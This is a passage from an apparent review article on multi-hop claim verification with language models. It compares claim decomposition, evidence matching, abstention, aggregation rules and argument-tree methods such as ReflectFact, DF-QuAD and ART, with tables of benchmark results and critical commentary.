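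The filter also hurt the final answers. It let through only 35% to 46% of the necessary paragraphs, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of exactly correct answers was 6.2 to 13.4 percentage points lower than with no filter. The paper's results don't fully support Kumar's conclusion that this filter is the worst option everywhere and does more damage as the answering model gets larger. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, the filter tied with the best practical alternative. On MuSiQue, it trailed the best alternative by 11.2 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 8.1 points with the 3-billion-parameter model.

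Kumar proposes comparing each paragraph with a sub-question rather than the whole question. MuSiQue's questions come already split, so they can be used to test the ideal case. For finding the paragraph needed for a later hop, the AUC was 0.546 with the original question and 0.840 with the correct sub-question. Those sub-questions had the earlier answers filled in, so they contained the bridge entity's name.

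Sub-questions written by Qwen2.5-7B helped much less. When the model saw only the original question, the AUC was 0.533, slightly worse than not splitting. When it also saw the top search result, the AUC rose to 0.637, but this gain disappeared if the result was the wrong paragraph and was close to zero on questions with three or four hops. Splitting helps the verifier mainly once the search has identified the bridge entity. Kumar did not test whether judging by sub-question improves the final answers.

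### ReflectFact

ReflectFact, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, resolves the bridge entities before it splits the claim. Its main version prompts GPT-4o-mini in five steps:

1. Locate: the model looks for a description that stands for an unnamed entity and writes a question about it, such as "Which band recorded 'Make Them Gold'?"
2. Search: it answers the question from the evidence.
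3. Replace: it puts the name into the claim in place of the description.
4. Decompose: it splits the rewritten claim into sub-questions and answers each from the evidence.
5. Combine: it reads the rewritten claim and the answers, without the evidence, and decides whether the claim is true.

Replacing a description with a name can remove the error that makes a claim false. In one example, a claim mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film", and a model replaces the phrase with *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016. The replacement removes the wrong year, so no later step can catch it.

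ReflectFact has two checks against such mistakes. The first, for steps that rely on evidence, compares the model's answers with and without the evidence. Zhao and colleagues use this to detect "evidence drift", or answering from memory. If the two answers agree, the model has to answer again and quote the passage that supports its answer. But agreement is a weak sign of drift, since the answers will often agree because both are right. A model could also keep its remembered answer and look for a quotation to fit it.

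The second check covers the steps that transform or combine text. The model receives a step's input and output and judges whether the output follows from the input. It also receives a reminder that the step is part of a fact-check, which is meant to stop it from treating a replacement like *War Dogs* as a success in itself. If the model finds an inconsistency, it repeats the step.

The table gives macro F1 by number of hops.

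| System | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | EX-FEVER, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 | 80.10 | 72.11 |
| ReflectFact | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 | 86.68 | 80.55 |
| ReflectFact without the drift check | 82.69 | 76.02 | 72.57 | 84.21 | 77.84 |
| ReflectFact without the reflection check | 80.68 | 73.77 | 69.98 | 84.04 | 76.68 |

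On HoVer, the reflection check adds 2.7 to 3.8 points and the drift check adds about 1 point. Both help more on longer claims. Zhao and colleagues also write that ReflectFact's advantage over ordinary prompting grows with the number of hops. With GPT-4o-mini, it does on EX-FEVER but not on HoVer, where the gain falls from 6.6 points at two hops to 4.9 at four.

All these scores come from tests with gold evidence, so they measure how well ReflectFact uses evidence, not how well it finds it. In a sample of 40 errors, 33 came from the step that writes and answers sub-questions, and most of those were statements the model had made up.

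### Matching evidence to each sub-claim

ReflectFact gives the model the same evidence for every sub-question. Akhter and colleagues tested whether it helps to give each sub-claim only its own evidence. They used 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, and news articles from within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, which people reviewed. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the shortest stretch of text that justified the label.

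Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims. It could answer only "true" or "false", because the researchers had dropped the 31% of rumours whose own label was "unverified". In the baseline, the model was given the unsplit claim and all its evidence. In the "repeated" condition, the full evidence appeared after every sub-claim. In the "matched" condition, each sub-claim came with only the text the students had marked for it.

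| Evidence | Source of sub-claim labels | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, no split | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Repeated | Students (gold) | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Matched | Students (gold) | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Repeated | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Matched | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Repeated | Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Matched | Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| Repeated | Graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.440 |
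| Matched | Graph neural network | 0.584 | 0.596 |

In the main result, matched evidence raised F1 by 0.0625 over the baseline. Repeated evidence raised it by 0.0229, which was not significant in a bootstrap test. In both conditions, the model was given gold labels showing which sub-claims were true. Without these labels, matched evidence scored below the baseline on F1, although slightly above it on balanced accuracy. The 0.0625 gain is therefore an upper bound that assumes perfect evidence selection and perfect sub-claim labels.

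Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence on two other datasets, without sub-claim labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a collection covering many topics, F1 fell by 0.0672, from 0.7550 to 0.6878. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, it fell by 0.0113, which could be chance. They take this as further evidence that splitting fails when the evidence isn't matched, but on the rumours the same label-free setup scored slightly above the baseline. The loss on MMM-Fact shows that repeating evidence can do harm. Neither dataset has matched evidence to compare with, so these results don't show whether matching would have helped.

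### Wrong labels and abstentions

The last four rows of the table are closer to real use, because a model supplied the sub-claim labels. With repeated evidence, balanced accuracy dropped to about 0.44, worse than guessing between true and false. Leaving the labels out would have given much better results. With matched evidence, predicted labels did little harm, although people had still chosen the evidence. These four rows come from a test split of only 240 sub-claims.

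Errors build up when a system has to get several sub-claims right, but their effect also depends on the kind of error. Qwen3-14B judged sub-claims better than the graph neural network, a smaller model that the researchers trained on this data, with a macro F1 of 56.9% against 45.8%. But with matched evidence, their labels led to similar final scores, 0.596 and 0.584.

Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the graph network abstaining more often. It answered "unverified" for 35.0% of sub-claims, compared with 15.8% for Qwen. Qwen labelled more sub-claims false, but only 27.6% of those labels were correct. They conclude that abstaining harms later steps less than a confident error does.

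That is plausible, since the final step can still use the evidence when a sub-claim is labelled "unverified", while a wrong "false" can mislead it. But the conclusion comes from comparing two models that differ in many other ways. Qwen's labels still gave the slightly higher score, and the graph network's result had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs. A direct test would change one model's wrong labels to "unverified" and measure the effect on the verdict. Abstaining also leaves false sub-claims undetected. The graph network caught only 3.9% of them, compared with 31.4% for Qwen.

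### Recognising that a hop is missing

A verifier has to detect incomplete evidence to abstain at the right time. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that the usual training examples don't teach this. Many examples of "not enough information" contain a fixed placeholder indicating that there is no evidence. A model can learn to recognise the placeholder without learning what evidence a claim requires.

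In May 2026 they tested this on HoVer by removing one necessary fact from a claim's evidence and leaving the rest, so the correct label should be "not enough information". A model trained on placeholders had an F1 of 1.000 for that label when tested on placeholders. On the claims with a missing fact, its F1 was 0.000 because it never chose the label. It called 43.1% of those claims supported and the rest refuted.

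One claim is that Brett Herron's team competes in two rugby competitions, the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. With one supporting fact removed, the model still gave "supported" a probability of 0.981. Training on missing-hop examples raised F1 to 0.835 and cut the share of false "supported" verdicts to 9.7%.

No one checked by hand whether the evidence in these HoVer cases was insufficient, and some of it may have been sufficient. For example, a full list of literature laureates would refute the Orwell claim even without the passage about the Berlin Wall. When people checked 250 similar examples from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, they found that 10.8% were wrongly labelled. Errors at that rate could not explain a score of zero. However, Qiu and colleagues don't name the model behind the HoVer results, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

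In their SciFact experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without fine-tuning recognised 96.3% of 54 human-checked cases of insufficient evidence, partly because it chose that label too often in general. Fine-tuning on a mixture of examples lowered this to 85.6%, but fine-tuning on placeholders lowered it to 1.1%, so this model's failure to recognise missing evidence came from the fine-tuning.

Verifiers also make the opposite mistake and abstain when the evidence is complete. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test with small collections, the single search ended in "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. Qwen 3.5 9B had been given all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these. It gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but an automatic rule overturned those verdicts, for example because the model hadn't marked any passage as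 agreeing with its verdict.

One of those claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because there was no supporting passage, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information".

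## How the sub-claim results are combined into a verdict

In the Labor Day example, the pipeline returned the wrong verdict at the last step even though the model had interpreted its evidence correctly. Similarly, two reasonable aggregation rules can turn the same sub-claim scores into opposite verdicts.

### The rules and their arithmetic

Suppose a verifier scores the three parts of the Orwell claim by how likely each is to be true. It gives 0.95 to "Orwell wrote the novel", 0.95 to "construction of the Wall began in 1961", and 0.10 to "Orwell won the literature prize that year". The system accepts a claim if its combined score is at least 0.5.

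| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical "and" | Is every score at least 0.5? | No | Reject |
| Minimum | Lowest of the three | 0.10 | Reject |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 | 0.09 | Reject |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.10) | 0.25 | Reject |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10) / 3 | 0.67 | Accept |
| Majority vote | Two of three scores are at least 0.5 | Yes | Accept |

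*Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation* (2021) explains the difference with a driving licence. A candidate must pass both the theory and driving tests, so a brilliant theory result doesn't make up for failing the driving test. The minimum and the product work this way, since neither can exceed the lowest score. An arithmetic mean lets the two correct parts about Orwell and the Wall make up for the incorrect part about the prize.

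The harmonic mean lies in between. It punishes a low score heavily, but enough good scores can still outweigh it: with nine parts at 0.95 and one at 0.10, it comes to 0.51 and the system accepts the claim. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) proposes a generalised power mean, a family that includes all three:

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

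Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. A designer can therefore control how strict the verdict is by changing only *p*.

Another weakness of averages is that they depend on how the splitter cut the claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that different splitting methods gave different FActScores (the share of facts that the source supports) for the same biographies. In the Orwell claim, adding the sub-claim "*Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a novel" would raise the mean without making the claim any truer. Chen and colleagues had a related problem when they predicted PolitiFact's ratings from the answers to sub-questions. For one claim, two "yes" and two "no" answers gave a prediction of "half-true", but PolitiFact had rated the claim "barely true" because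 the questions were not equally important.

Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, averaged the score of the original claim with the scores of up to two sub-claims. Macro F1 on English numerical claims fell from 58.98 without splitting to 55.79 with it. They attribute the drop to noise from the splitting, but the training labels may also have contributed. Each sub-claim was given the verdict of the whole claim, so a true part of a false claim was labelled false.

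Evidence for a single sub-claim needs a more lenient rule, because one good passage can be enough. Kamoi and colleagues score a sub-claim against each chunk of a document and keep the highest score. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages over five sentences, weighted by relevance, but leaves out the "neutral" probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences can't drown out one that settles the matter. Combining the highest score for each sub-claim with the minimum across sub-claims gives

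score(*C*) = minⱼ maxₑ P(entailment | *e*, *s*ⱼ),

where *e* runs over the passages and *s*ⱼ over the sub-claims. This works only if the split has gone far enough. If a sub-claim still needs two passages, neither will score highly alone.

### Three labels and the refute-first rule

Many verifiers return labels rather than scores, and "not enough information" then needs a place in the rule. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give a simple order of precedence:

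1. If any sub-claim is refuted, refute the claim.
2. Otherwise, if any sub-claim lacks enough information, return "not enough information".
3. Otherwise, support the claim.

The paper illustrates the rule with a claim from SciFact that a gene variant called APOE4 increases the production of one protein and the phosphorylation of another, "causing" certain neurons to degenerate. According to the evidence, it delays the degeneration. The verifier, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, accepted the whole claim. After splitting, it supported the two parts about proteins and refuted the third, so the rule refuted the claim. A majority vote would have accepted the claim by two to one. This difference matters because the paper describes its rule inconsistently. According to the setup, the majority label decides, but according to the discussion of SciFact, it doesn't.

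With CREDENCE's splitting, accuracy on SciFact rose from 54.1% to 79.9%. But 124 of the 188 claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66.0%, well above the verifier without splitting. A rule that refutes the whole claim when any part is refuted would gain accuracy on such a set even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones. Balanced accuracy would separate better judgment from a bias toward "refuted", but the comparison includes only plain accuracy.

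### How errors add up

Suppose a claim has *n* sub-claims, the verifier labels each correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. Under the "and" rule, a claim whose parts are all true passes only if the verifier gets every one right:

P(pass | all true) = *p*ⁿ = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Now suppose one of the five parts is false. The claim passes only if the verifier misses the false part and also accepts the four true ones:

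P(pass | one false) = (1 − *p*) *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.07.

The system rejects 93% of these false claims but also 41% of the true ones. To pass 90% of true claims with five parts, the verifier would have to be right about each part 97.9% of the time.

Majority voting tends to accept false claims instead. With the same verifier, it would pass 99% of the fully true claims but also 95% of the claims with one false part, since the four true parts usually outvote the false one.

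The 93% also overstates how accurate the trace is. The verifier labels all five parts correctly only 59% of the time, whether or not one of them is false. The other 34 percentage points are correct rejections with at least one wrong label. In about 3 of those points, the verifier misses the false part and rejects the claim because it labels a true part false. More than a third of the correct rejections would therefore give the reader some wrong information about which parts failed.

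*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) softens the "and" rule. Two small models check each directly stated sub-claim, and the system marks it unsupported only if both models do. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a five-part true claim now passes with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. But the system also catches a false part only if both models do, so the rejection rate for five-part claims with one false part falls from 93% to 82%.

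None of these figures survives if errors are shared, and in multi-hop checking they often are. One verifier judges all the parts, frequently from the same passages. A wrong name from an early step also spoils every later sub-claim that contains it. Without assuming independence, all that the individual probabilities establish is a range:

max(0, Σ*p*ⱼ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ min *p*ⱼ.

When a system judges each of five sub-claims with 0.9 accuracy and accepts a claim only if it judges all five true, its chance of accepting a true claim ranges from 0.50, if the errors never fall on the same claim, to 0.90, if they always do. Its chance of rejecting a claim with one false part lies between 0.90 and 1.00, so the overlap between errors mostly affects how many true claims the system wrongly rejects.

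Sub-claims from the same claim are not independent. In WiCE, 55.8% of sub-claims are supported, so if they were independent, only about 17% of three-part claims would be fully supported. The actual share for all claims is 33.0%, probably because a page that supports one part of a sentence is likely to support the rest.

Asking several models to vote doesn't remove errors the models share. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), adding more large models to a panel of judges improved its accuracy only slightly, and the panel still did worse than GPT-4o alone. The models' judgements were strongly correlated, so they tended to be wrong on the same cases.

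King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) compared the rules on identical trees in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, although their claims were about whether an AI agent had completed a task, not about facts in the world. Qwen-3.8 27B split each claim and scored the parts. On 192 business-software tasks, the average gap between the combined score and the actual success rate was 0.13 for the product, 0.28 for the minimum and 0.51 for the arithmetic mean. The product had the smallest gap because it gave lower scores and agents usually fail on this benchmark. It was slightly worse than the other two at ranking successes above failures.

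One of their cases closely resembles the worked example above. Two parts of a claim scored 0.95 and 0.93, but a third scored 0.10 because the agent had entered a forbidden value. The overall score was 0.08. The agent had then corrected the value and finished the task, but the tree left out the correction. Under a strict rule, a low score on any sub-claim is enough to reject the whole claim, even if the verifier has misjudged that sub-claim.

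### When "and" is the wrong rule

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a claim is true exactly when all its parts are. Many claims don't work that way.

Causal claims are one kind, as the sumo wrestler's match-fixing showed. CREDENCE prompts the model to split "A because B" into A and B. "Orwell died in 1950 because he had published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the year before" would become two true sub-claims and pass, although he died of tuberculosis. A system needs a third sub-claim about the cause, and evidence for a cause is usually harder to find than evidence for a date.

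Comparisons also lose their meaning when they are split. "Sholokhov won the prize before Andrić" becomes two true statements, that Sholokhov won it and that Andrić won it. The claim is false because Sholokhov won in 1965 and Andrić in 1961, so the system has to extract both years and compare them. If a claim is marked true whenever all its sub-claims are true, the system will also accept claims whose parts are accurate but whose implication is false, such as Joe Biden's comparison of statistics from different periods.

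The "and" rule can also reject true claims when they contain alternatives. "Either Orwell or Andrić won the 1961 prize" is true, but the rule rejects it because Orwell didn't win. ProgramFC can handle such claims because its programs can combine results with "or" and "not". Negation also causes trouble when a system counts "yes" answers. Chen and colleagues describe a claim that a person implied something, paired with the question of whether the person did *not* imply it, so a "no" answer supports the claim.

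A splitter can also add sub-claims that the original claim doesn't depend on. When sub-claims are combined with "and", each unnecessary one is another chance to reject a true claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight drop in fact-checking performance to requiring support for every atomic fact, including inessential ones that are hard to verify. King and colleagues had three models judge whether each sub-claim in a tree was necessary. For the trees that Qwen-3.8 27B built on the business tasks, the average share judged necessary was between 42% and 64%, depending on the judging model.

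A system can replace the fixed rule with a language model that reads the claim and the results and writes the verdict. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) prompts this "arbitrator" not to rely solely on the majority, to disregard models that lack information, and to lean towards a model that has specific evidence even when the others don't. Such a model can take the word "because" into account. But nobody can calculate in advance how it will weigh a given set of labels, and Akhter and colleagues' results with predicted labels show that wrong labels can badly mislead it.

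### Claim trees

Some systems use a tree, with the claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In HalluTree, which checks summaries against their sources, GPT-4o splits the summary into sub-claims and sorts them into three groups. It discards opinions and other statements that can't be verified. Two small models check sub-claims about what the source states directly. For sub-claims that need inference, GPT-4o lists supporting facts, judges the sub-claim from them, then writes out the reasoning as numbered steps and checks each one. The summary passes only if every remaining sub-claim passes.

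One claim in WiCE is that SriLankan Airlines operates an all-Airbus fleet except for its discontinued air-taxi service. The tree shows that the source confirms the end of the air taxis but doesn't describe the current fleet, so a reader knows which half still needs checking.

HalluTree was more accurate when it sorted sub-claims into directly stated ones and inferences. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.6% over five datasets, compared with 67.2% when it treated every sub-claim as directly stated and 72.6% when it treated every one as an inference. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that gives no reasons, averaged 76.1%.

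### Argument trees

The children in an argument tree are reasons to believe or doubt the claim, rather than parts of it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough". This claim has no obvious parts to check, but one can argue for it (milk is a traditional remedy) or against it (no scientific study confirms it).

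In their system, a language model writes one supporting and one attacking argument, and then gives each a strength between 0 and 1. It can also write arguments for and against those arguments. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues had published in 2016, then works from the bottom of the tree to the top. It first combines the attackers' strengths *a*ᵢ and the supporters' strengths *b*ᵢ:

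*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

*S* = 1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)…

A side with no arguments gets 0. If the claim starts with a base score *v*₀, its final strength is

- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*A* − *S*) when *A* ≥ *S*,
- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*S* − *A*) when *S* > *A*.

The system accepts a claim whose strength is above 0.5.

Suppose the Orwell claim starts at 0.5. The supporting argument is that Orwell was among the most influential writers of the century (0.4), and the attacking argument is that he died in 1950 (0.9). The claim's strength is then 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.25, so the system rejects it.

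If someone objects to the attack that the prize has gone to dead writers before, and this objection has a strength of 0.6, the attack falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is below 0.4, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52 and passes. The objection is true but irrelevant, since those winners died after their nomination. The formula doesn't account for this unless the model gives the objection a low score or someone adds a reply.

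DF-QuAD also treats the arguments on one side as if they were independent. Two attackers that each have a strength of 0.5 combine to 0.75, even if the second only rewords the first.

Freedman and colleagues found that their trees were about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting, but that accuracy depended on the base score. On 500 medical exam claims, GPT-4o was 85% accurate when it answered directly and 82% when it stated its confidence in the claim. A tree that used a similar confidence estimate as its base score was 83% accurate. Accuracy fell to 74% with a neutral base score of 0.5, where only the arguments affected the verdict. The nine-point difference between the trees therefore comes from the base score, which the arguments don't explain.

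### Pairwise tournaments in ART

A model that scores arguments one at a time may not use the scale consistently. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, therefore have a judge model compare each supporting argument with each attacking one and choose the stronger. They fit the results with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings:

P(*a* beats *b*) = θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b).

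ART scales the ratings θ so they add up to 1, averages each one with its argument's original strength, and then applies DF-QuAD. In the Orwell example, if the judge prefers the attack, the ratings are 1 for the attack and 0 for the support. The attack's strength becomes (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95, the support's becomes (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.20, and the claim's score falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

The main results use one argument on each side, so the tournament is a single comparison. If the claim starts at 0.5 and one argument wins, that comparison decides the verdict, because the winner always ends up at least as strong as the loser. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote and judged the arguments.

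| Method | MedClaim | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Tree without comparisons | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| ART, one argument per side | 69.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| ART, two arguments per side | 67.4 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| ART, two levels | 56.0 | 58.2 | 63.0 |

Comparing the arguments works better than Freedman and colleagues' method, but with this model neither beats asking for the answer directly. ART scores 13 to 18 points lower with a second level of arguments. These figures contradict Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that ART is consistently more accurate than the alternatives.

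ART looks better with smaller models, but the gain seems to come from using a stronger model as the judge. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps, Mistral-7B scored 59.4% when it answered directly and 70.0% with ART when the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the judge. Llama scored 81.0% on the same claims by itself. When Mistral judged its own arguments, ART scored 58.4%.

### What a reader can contest

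A reader who disagrees with an argument tree can change an argument's strength, remove an argument or add one, and the formula recalculates the verdict. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. Lowering that strength to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

Under DF-QuAD, strengthening a point in a claim's favour provably never lowers the claim's score, and strengthening a point against it never raises the score. Either change may have no effect, for example when the claim's strength is already 0 or 1. This doesn't guarantee that a reader's changes make the verdict more accurate. A mistaken reader can overturn a correct verdict as easily as a well-informed reader can fix a wrong one, and there is no rule for what evidence would justify 0.5 instead of 0.9. Contesting a claim tree is more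 constrained, because the dispute is about whether a source supports a particular statement. Someone who doubts that Orwell failed to win the 1961 prize can check the list of laureates.

A final strength of 0.25 doesn't mean that one in four such claims is true, because it comes from scores that a model assigned when prompted. Freedman and colleagues also did not tune the threshold of 0.5. ART's judge picks the stronger argument without looking anything up, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave arguments backed by sources such as Wikipedia to future work. The formula guarantees that the verdict follows from the scores, but the model could have scored an argument highly because the argument supported the answer it would have given anyway. Neither team tested whether readers can find the faulty argument in a tree when the verdict is wrong.

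## Whether splitting gives more accurate verdicts than direct classification

With Llama 3.3 70B, ART's argument trees gave less accurate verdicts than asking the model directly. In similar comparisons on sub-claim pipelines, splitting has often improved accuracy with weak verifiers and on long texts, but often reduced it with stronger verifiers on short claims. These results are hard to compare because splitting can change both which evidence the system finds and how well the verifier judges it.

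### Three splitters and three verifiers

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested three ways of splitting claims with three verifiers on four datasets. Two contain short claims, 382 from WiCE and 400 from ClaimDecomp, which average about 35 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other two contain chatbot answers. The 184 ChatGPT answers, from FELM, average 67 tokens, and the 396 Bing Chat answers average 352.

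GPT-4o-mini split each text using one of three published prompts, from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE. The FActScore prompt extracts atomic facts and produces the most sub-claims, while the VeriScore prompt keeps only statements that can be checked against evidence. For each sub-claim, the system searched for evidence and a verifier assigned a score. The system accepted the text if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. The baseline searched with the whole text and judged it as a single claim.

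The verifiers were AlignScore (a classifier with 355 million parameters), MiniCheck-7B (a larger classifier), and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing would score 50.

| Dataset | Verifier | No split | VeriScore | WiCE prompt | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
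| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Bing Chat | MiniCheck-7B | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
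| Bing Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

On WiCE, every splitter made MiniCheck-7B worse, while two of the three slightly helped AlignScore. Across all datasets, splitting raised balanced accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons with AlignScore, but in only 3 of 12 with MiniCheck-7B and 3 of 9 with GPT-4o-mini. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. Even with splitting, AlignScore's best score on WiCE was 23 points below MiniCheck-7B's score without it.

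Splitting looks better on the chatbot answers, where it produced the highest score on both datasets, but the margins are small. On FELM, the best system with splitting beat the best one without it by 2.0 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score on 184 answers (about 3.5 points).

Hu and colleagues also report large F1 gains for MiniCheck-7B on these answers, but those gains overstate the benefit of splitting. On FELM, splitting with FActScore's prompt raised F1 from 48.1 to 67.5 but slightly lowered balanced accuracy. The verifier accepted 81% of the supported answers, up from 38%, but also 68% of the unsupported ones, up from 25%. Labeling every answer "supported" would give an F1 of 70.0.

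### Four kinds of splitting error

To find out what went wrong, Hu and colleagues read cases in which the baseline was right and the split version wrong. They sorted the faults into four kinds:

- **Omission.** The split leaves out a detail or a logical link. One claim says that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The sub-claims cover the visas and the deportations but not the reason.
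- **Ambiguity.** A sub-claim doesn't make sense alone. A claim about Robert Koch and tuberculosis produced "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which could be about any bacterium.
- **Over-decomposition.** The split produces trivial or repetitive sub-claims. A chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter jet produced "I am an AI language model".
- **Alteration.** The split changes the meaning. A claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became four statements that they did *not*. All four are true, so a system that checked them correctly would accept the false claim.

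GPT-4o then checked all the splits for these errors, and it agreed with human judgement in 83% of a sample of 100. FActScore's prompt, which aims for atomicity, led to far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore's, which aims for verifiability, tended to omit context.

Asking the model to find and repair its own splitting errors improved accuracy. The gain was largest with FActScore's prompt, where balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9 to 67.0 with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. But the repair prompt also let the model return a text whole if it decided no splitting was needed, so some of the gain may come from undoing splits. The repaired version was only 1.7 points better than never splitting.

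### Simpler judgements against added noise

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Their model is

accuracy without splitting = *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*),

accuracy with splitting = *A*(*k*ₛ) × (1 − *D*) × (1 − *R*),

where *k*ₒ is the complexity of the original text and *k*ₛ the average complexity of its sub-claims. The other terms are error rates: *e* for a single search, *R* for all the sub-claims' searches together, and *D* for the splitting itself.

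Suppose a single search spoils 5% of verdicts, and splitting, which needs more searches, spoils 15%. With splitting, a weak verifier that is right about 60% of whole claims and 75% of sub-claims would improve from 57% to 64%. A strong one that is right about 85% and 90% would fall from 81% to 77%, because its 5-point advantage on sub-claims is smaller than the loss from the extra searches.

The model is useful for thinking about the problem, but it predicts little. Its error rates were not measured, so it could be made to fit either a gain or a loss after the fact. It also assumes that any error makes the final verdict wrong, although a pipeline can misdate the Berlin Wall and still correctly reject the Orwell claim.

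Three experiments test whether the effect of splitting depends on how complex the claims are. One lengthened WiCE's claims by adding the sentences that came before them. MiniCheck-7B then scored 55.5 without splitting and 55.6 to 56.5 with it, so the loss from splitting disappeared. This is weak evidence, because the claims kept their original labels even though the added sentences contained facts of their own. Another experiment cut the FELM answers into short claims. Splitting had slightly helped with two of the three prompts on the full answers, but it slightly hurt with all three on the short claims.

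In the third and most informative experiment, the researchers joined statements from the Bing Chat answers into texts of one to nine statements and told GPT-4o exactly how many sub-claims to write. Splitting lowered F1 for single statements, from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For texts of nine statements, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

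But a multi-hop claim can be short. The Orwell claim is one sentence, and it is hard to verify because it doesn't name the author or the year. None of these four datasets is built around bridge entities. HoVer is, and ReflectFact beat a single prompt on it, but splitting may account for only part of that gain, since ReflectFact also resolves the bridge entities and checks its own steps.

### Keeping the evidence the same

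Searching separately for each sub-claim makes it hard to tell whether splitting helps the verifier itself. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the classifiers of the same name, avoids this problem by checking whole claims and their atomic facts against the same documents. Its benchmark combines ten datasets, mostly of sentences written by language models. A claim usually had two to four atomic facts and counted as supported only if all of them were.

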